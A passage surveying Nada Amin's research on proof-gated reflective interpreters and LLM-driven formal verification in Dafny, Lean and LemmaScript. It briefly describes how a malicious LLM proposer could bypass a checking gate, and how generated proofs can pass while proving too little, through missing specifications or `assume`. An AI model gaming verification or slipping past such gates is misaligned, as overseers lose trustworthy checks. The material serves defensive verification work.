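A counter is harmless, but a program could also change the rule for addition. Then nobody could tell what `(+ 1 2)` means without knowing everything that had run before. In a related result, Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 that if programs can inspect the text of any expression, two expressions are interchangeable only if they are identical apart from the names of their variables. For example, `(+ x x)` and `(* 2 x)` are not interchangeable, because a program could check which one it had received. Compilers depend on replacing expressions with equivalent ones to make programs faster.

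In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, an invited paper for the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS), Amin (2026) argues that researchers retreated from reflection because they had no practical way to check the changes it allows. She proposes requiring a proof with each change. The substrate is the system that changes, such as an interpreter. A proposer, which can be a person, an LLM or a search program, submits a change with evidence that it is acceptable. A gate, ideally small and mechanical, checks the evidence against a policy and admits or refuses the change.

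She thinks this has become realistic for two reasons. LLMs can write both the change and the proof, and proof checkers such as Lean now work at scale. These checkers have small kernels, which make it safe to accept proofs from untrusted sources, even from an LLM that is wrong or malicious, as long as the kernel is correct.

Her example concerns the expression `(2 3 4)`. It is normally an error, because 2 is not a function. The proposed change, which comes from Black, makes a number in first position multiply the numbers after it, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24. The program requests it like this:

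```scheme
(em (set! base-apply multn))
```

`em` moves up one level, `base-apply` is the rule for calling functions, and `multn` is its replacement. The gate admits only conservative extensions, meaning changes that leave the result of every previously working call the same. `multn` treats a call differently only if it begins with a number, and all such calls used to fail. Everything else goes to the old rule, so `(+ 1 2)` is still 3. Amin supplies a Lean proof that the change is a conservative extension, and the gate admits it.

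Another proposed change doubles every numeric result. That would turn `(+ 1 2)` into 6, so no valid proof exists and the gate rejects the change, no matter who proposes it. Amin's *lean-emerald*, one of several prototypes she has written in Lean, also shows what happens if the gate accepts everything. Both changes then take effect, so `(2 3 4)` gives 48 and `(+ 1 2)` gives 6.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the policy. Conservative extension places no limits on calls that used to fail, so a change that made `(2 3 4)` equal 0 would also pass. It rules out repairs too, because correcting a wrong answer from the old interpreter would change an existing result. This is a serious restriction for a system meant to improve itself. The paper allows for other policies, such as meeting a specification, but then somebody has to write a strong enough specification.

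Programs can also change the policies, since each policy is stored one level up, where a program can replace it if the next gate allows the change. Amin's *lean-grey* contains a proof that a simplified tower stays safe if every policy in it and every policy a program could install is sound. It also contains a counterexample without this condition, in which a policy that accepts everything lets a program make built-in operations return 0. The condition has to come from outside the tower. Amin suspects, by analogy with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no program inside could verify it, but she has not yet proved this.

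In Amin's *lean-green*, Anthropic's model Claude proposes the changes. Claude writes only the change, and the gate compares it with a template instead of checking a new proof. Amin has proved that, under certain conditions, the strict template is safe for the first change to the rule for calls. A looser template accepts any rule that starts by testing for a number, so it would accept a rule that returned 0 for everything else, which would break `(+ 1 2)`. Lean also processes Claude's text before the gate checks it, so a malicious command in that text could bypass the gate. Amin describes this part as a demonstration, not a security boundary.

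The LICS paper leaves the general theory for the logicians in its audience to develop. The open questions are which equivalences between programs still hold when every change has to pass a gate, and which substrates and gates can never work together.

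## From 2024: language models, verified code and Midspiral

The gate in Amin's LICS paper can accept changes from an untrusted proposer because every change comes with a proof. Much of her work since 2024 applies the same division of labour to ordinary programs. An LLM writes the code and the proof, and a verifier such as Dafny accepts only what it can check.

Amin's course for a July 2026 summer school in Lisbon was called "The LLM-Verifier Interface". According to FoPSS's *6th Summer School on Foundations of Programming and Software Systems* (2026), its subject is how to build effective systems that stay sound whatever the LLM does. Besides rejecting bad programs at the end, a verifier can guide a search, provide feedback or help to train a model, and Amin has tried all three in her projects.

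### VerMCTS: checking a program while the LLM writes it

*VerMCTS* (Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, including Amin and Byrd, 2024) combines an LLM with a verifier by checking the program piece by piece as the LLM writes it. The simplest way to combine the two is to generate a whole program, check it and start again if it fails, but this wastes work because an error in line 5 spoils everything after it.

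In one of their test problems, the LLM has to define arithmetic expressions such as x + 0 in Dafny, write a function that evaluates them and write an optimiser that removes every addition of zero. It then has to prove that the optimiser never changes an expression's value.

VerMCTS adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play Go. The search keeps a tree of partial programs and spends most of its effort on the promising branches. Each round goes like this:

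1. The search picks a partial program. It favours those whose continuations have passed the verifier, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
2. The LLM adds code until there is something the verifier can judge, such as a complete function.
3. If the verifier rejects the addition, the search discards it and lowers the score of the program it started from. Nothing the LLM wrote later could repair the error, because it only ever adds to the end.
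4. If the verifier accepts the addition, the longer program joins the tree with a good score. If the program is also complete, the search is over.
5. Otherwise the search updates the scores of all the earlier programs on that branch and begins another round.

The search can also return to an earlier point and ask the LLM for a different continuation, because passing the verifier is a weaker signal than failing. For example, the LLM might write an optimiser that turns every expression into 0. Dafny accepts the function because it is valid on its own. The flaw appears only when the LLM tries to prove that the optimiser preserves the value of every expression, and the search then has to go back so the LLM can write another optimiser.

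The team wrote nine problems in Dafny and posed six of them in Coq too, for a total of 15. Since the LLM also wrote the theorem, it could have proved something easier than the problem required. The team therefore appended its own statement of the theorem, which the LLM never saw. The verifier would accept this statement only if the LLM had proved what was required.

Their measure, pass@T, is the chance of success before the LLM has produced T tokens, the word fragments in which LLMs write. This makes the comparison fair, because one tree search can use many times the tokens of a single attempt. With 5,000 tokens, VerMCTS succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than repeated generation of whole programs. Its success rate in Dafny was about four times as high, and in Coq repeated generation solved nothing. One of the Dafny problems and three of the Coq problems were not solved by any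 method.

These were small exercises, and the team tuned the settings on one of them. The LLM was Phind-CodeLlama, an open model with 34 billion parameters that the team described as relatively weak. It did worse when it was shown the verifier's error messages and allowed to try again than when it started over. Later results on Dafny went against this finding.

### Hints for Dafny

Sometimes the code and the specification are both right and Dafny still can't find the proof. The Dafny project's blog gives the example of a method that finds a whole-number square root, shown here with different names:

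```dafny
method Root(x: nat) returns (k: nat)
  ensures k * k <= x < (k + 1) * (k + 1)
{
  k := 0;
  while (k + 1) * (k + 1) <= x
    invariant k * k <= x
  {
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Dafny rejects this correct program if the line that begins with "invariant" is removed. An invariant is a statement that holds before a loop starts and after every pass through it. Dafny can't check the loop pass by pass, because the number of passes isn't known in advance, so it relies on the invariant. When the loop stops, its condition must be false, which gives half of the specification, that x is less than (k + 1)². The invariant gives the other half.

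Gabriel Poesia, Chloe Loughridge and Amin built dafny-annotator in 2024 to find such hints. An LLM only has to suggest five hints, not where to put them. The tool tries each one at every possible place in the method and keeps the first that Dafny can prove. It repeats this until the whole method verifies, up to five times. A bad suggestion does no harm because a hint changes neither the code nor the specification.

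The team then trained two small open models for the job by removing hints one at a time from annotated programs and having the models restore them. They had 1,000 human-written programs from GitHub. To get more, they built DafnySynth, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate ideas for programs, write the programs, add hints and extend them step by step while Dafny checked the results. This produced 699 programs for $10 in fees. Dafny could fully verify only 46, but the collection contained 1,107 valid hints for training.

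| Model | Before training | Trained on human programs | Trained on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| Code Llama 7B | 6% | 39.8% | 39.8% |

The increase from 15.7% to 50.6% is large, but the test had only 83 programs, so the number of successes rose from 13 to 42. The synthetic programs did not improve Code Llama's results.

Loughridge, Sun and colleagues, including Amin and Max Tegmark of MIT, assembled more than 750 programs, about 53,000 lines in all, for *DafnyBench* (2025), which first appeared in 2024. The best LLM restored enough hints to verify 68% of the programs. *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026) has since reached 86%, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) has reached 92.7%. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported a rise from 68% to 96% on "pure Dafny verification" within a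 year.

AxDafny returns Dafny's error messages to the LLM, along with notes on earlier attempts, for up to 20 rounds. Returning error messages had failed in the VerMCTS experiments. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% of DafnyBench in a single attempt and 92.7% with AxDafny. Some of the gain must come from the extra attempts, but current models can clearly use feedback that the 2024 model could not.

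Restoring hints is also easier than writing both a program and its proof. Breen and colleagues required the LLM to do both for 250 competition problems, which they translated into Dafny specifications. AxDafny solved 56.4% of the problems, but only 28% of the hardest group.

### Formal Disco and the Kempner Institute

LLMs learn programming languages from examples, and Dafny has few. Breen and colleagues found about 400 million Python files on GitHub but only 120,000 Dafny files. Amin's group has tried to close this gap with a much larger successor to DafnySynth. *Formal Disco* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, which produces programs in Dafny, Verus (a verifier for Rust) and Frama-C, a tool Amin had used for her HTTP parser.

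An LLM reads the introductory file of a random software project, together with a few snippets of the language's documentation, and sketches a verified program on a related theme. If the verifier rejects the sketch, another LLM worker tries up to three times to repair it. Once a program passes, a third worker adds something to it, and the cycle continues. Without the introductory files, Claude kept writing textbook exercises about stacks and search trees.

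The group used Claude models for the first runs. It then trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, on the successful attempts and used it for the later runs. After five rounds of training, Qwen2.5-Coder matched or beat Claude at all three jobs in Dafny and Verus.

A model trained only on programs that pass could learn to write only trivial ones. To prevent this, the group rewarded rarity. A program scores −log₂ p for a feature such as its arrangement of loops, where p is the share of programs with the same arrangement. If half of all programs contain one simple loop, each scores 1, while a program with an arrangement found in one out of 64 scores 6. The average of these scores is the collection's entropy, which is zero if all programs have the same arrangement. In each round the group trained Qwen only on the third of the successful attempts that ranked highest for rarity on at least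 one of four features.

The four features are the number of hints, the size of the proofs, the arrangement of loops and the length of the code. None of them measures whether a specification contains any property worth proving.

The group released more than 100,000 verified programs. It also used them to train Qwen for two practical tasks, with these results:

| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Claude Opus 4.5 |
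|---|---|---|---|
| Add hints in Verus, one attempt | 8.7% | 43% | 43% |
| Add hints in Dafny, 16 attempts | 19.5% | 40.4% | 41.4% (one attempt) |
| Prove lemmas in Dafny, one attempt | 4.5% | 25.5% | 61.6% |

Before the project's release, Amin made a bolder claim for it in an application on the funding site Manifund, writing that the data made open models better than Claude Opus in a single attempt. The application is clearly hers, since it is in the first person and lists VerMCTS, the collapsed towers and the flaw in Java among the applicant's own work. In the published results, the trained Qwen tied with a Claude model from November 2025 on one task and did clearly worse on another. It improved greatly on the untrained Qwen in every row of the results, though, and the training was basic. Claude reasoned step by step before answering, which the group hadn't trained Qwen to do.

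Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, gave Amin a 2026 Accelerator Award for her team's work on DafnySynth. *Nada Amin, Sitan Chen Appointed Kempner Institute Associate Faculty Members* (John, 2026) reports that the institute also appointed her to its associate faculty for three years from 1 July 2026. The 8 July announcement calls her an associate professor. Her biography for a talk in Berlin still lists her as an assistant professor. The talk's abstract mentions Opus 4.5, so it dates from November 2025 or later.

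### Midspiral and LemmaScript

Few professional programmers write Dafny. Amin and Fernanda Graciolli founded the company Midspiral to bring verification to more widely used languages. One of its early tools, lemmafit, has Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write a web application's logic in a verified language and prove guarantees about it, for example that the quantity in a shopping cart is never negative. Graciolli noted in *New open tool* that the first version worked only for new projects.

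Amin then built LemmaScript for code that already exists. In a later newsletter Graciolli explained that they wanted the code they proved to be closer to the code that runs. The programmer keeps the original TypeScript and adds a specification in comments, much as Google's programmers had added types for the Closure Compiler. This function, adapted from an example in Midspiral's documentation, forces a number into a given range:

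```typescript
//@ contract Clamps x into the range from min to max.
//@ requires min <= max
//@ ensures min <= \result && \result <= max
function clamp(x: number, min: number, max: number) {
  return x < min ? min : x > max ? max : x;
}
```

The "ensures" line works as in Dafny, and "requires" states what must be true before the call. LemmaScript translates the function and both conditions into Dafny or Lean, and an LLM adds any hints and lemmas the proof needs. Midspiral's *LemmaScript (Tech Preview)* allows the LLM to add lines to the Dafny translation but not to change or delete any, so the LLM can't make a proof easier by altering the function. Adding lines still carries some risk, because Dafny's `assume` command makes it accept a statement without proof. For one case study, Midspiral lists 753 checked conditions and no use of `assume`.

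The proof is about the translation, so it holds for the TypeScript only if the two behave alike. They might differ on numbers, as with Java's 32-bit integers, because TypeScript's ordinary numbers can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion. The rest of the program may also be unverified and could call `clamp` with the limits reversed. LemmaScript can generate a runtime check for this. Midspiral still calls the tool a preview whose semantics are changing, although Amin's application mentions more than 20 case studies.

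### The gap between proof and intent

The usual objection to this approach is that a proof may prove the wrong thing. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often that could happen. They reproduced an existing method in which an LLM, here Claude Opus 4.7, solves programming problems by way of Dafny. On one set of simple problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions. But 94.7% of the accepted solutions had no "ensures" line, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program terminates, but not whether its answer was right.

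Their own system requires a specification, which an LLM also writes. Even so, 11% of the verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another. Vempaty and colleagues caution that a failed test doesn't always mean the specification is faulty. Still, these rates are far too high to treat "verified" as meaning "correct".

Amin's reply to the objection is claimcheck, which she built during a hackathon for Claude Code. Graciolli calls the problem "the intent gap". In the version for LemmaScript, an LLM translates the "requires" and "ensures" lines back into English. Its prompt leaves out the programmer's contract, because an LLM that had read the contract might include it in the translation even if the formulas didn't express it. An LLM then compares the translation with the contract. Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* lists the possible verdicts. A contract is marked "confirmed"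 if the conditions express it, "disputed" if they are weaker or express something else, and "gap" if no conditions back it up.

This would catch many of the failures that Vempaty and colleagues found, especially the missing specifications. But both the translation and the comparison depend on an LLM's judgement, so a "confirmed" from claimcheck is weaker evidence than Dafny's acceptance of a program, which requires a proof. Claimcheck's documentation gives no error rate.

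The `clamp` example shows how easily such an opinion can go wrong. The documentation presents its version, which has equivalent conditions and a slightly longer contract, as the one where English and specification agree. Yet this body would satisfy the conditions too:

```typescript
return min;
```

The result is always in the range, so the proof would succeed. But clamping 5 to the range 0 to 10 should give 5, not 0. The specification doesn't require x to stay the same when it is already in the range. This example was meant to show a faithful specification, but it has the same mistake as the absolute-value function that always returned 3.

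Sometimes the English is incomplete as well. AxDafny verified 75 of the 100 easiest competition problems, but only 32 of those programs passed the competition's own tests. The others ran out of time or memory, which the specifications didn't mention, but none gave a wrong answer. If the contract doesn't mention speed either, claimcheck won't find a mismatch. Writing for a verification company, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and the choice of what to model.

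### Her case for tools over training

In the Manifund application, Amin asks for $10,000 to develop LemmaScript, with the aim of making the code AI puts on the internet "safe and bug-free". She argues that most people in verification are working on the wrong problem, training models to get better at proofs, often in mathematics, while coding agents publish huge amounts of faulty code, some of which becomes training data for the next models. In her view, this training solves "only a tiny sliver of the problem", because the best LLMs can already write the proofs "relatively easily" with good tools.

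Recent work by others supports much of this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). EconoTimes' *Harmonic Adds Formal Checks for C Software and Verilog Hardware* (2026) reports that the start-up Harmonic extended its Aristotle system to C programs and hardware designs in autumn 2026. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) introduced a tool that turns existing tests into verification tasks.

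But Amin's own academic work supports training models for this task. *Formal Disco*, on which Amin is one of two corresponding authors, states that current LLMs, especially open ones, are still limited at writing verified programs, and attributes this to a shortage of examples. Training also makes small models useful. *DafnyPro* reports a trained model with 7 billion parameters that reaches 68% on DafnyBench, matching the best system of 2024. Such a model is far cheaper to run than a frontier model. Midspiral can build on whichever commercial model is best, but anyone who wants an open model that does this well has to train it. AxDafny's 28% on hard problems also doesn't fit "relatively easily", even if newer models would now do better.

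In her Meetup abstract for the Berlin talk, Amin argues that AI makes verification at scale both possible and necessary. She reports that since Opus 4.5 a model can work on a lemma for half an hour and produce a complete proof. She also finds Dafny almost always easier for LLMs than Lean, where the same problem is sometimes intractable. Bursuc and colleagues also report a higher success rate in Dafny, with LLMs producing verified programs for 82% of their Dafny specifications and 27% of their Lean ones, although the two sets contained different problems.

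Her other main claim is that verification leads an agent to better and sometimes faster solutions. In the Manifund application, she acknowledges that the evidence for this is still anecdotal and proposes to measure the effect.

All these statements are about faulty code. In the application, the talk abstract and the course description, Amin takes no position on wider risks from AI, such as people losing control of AI systems. Her LICS paper comes closest to addressing those risks, with a gate designed to work even if the LLM proposing the changes is malicious.
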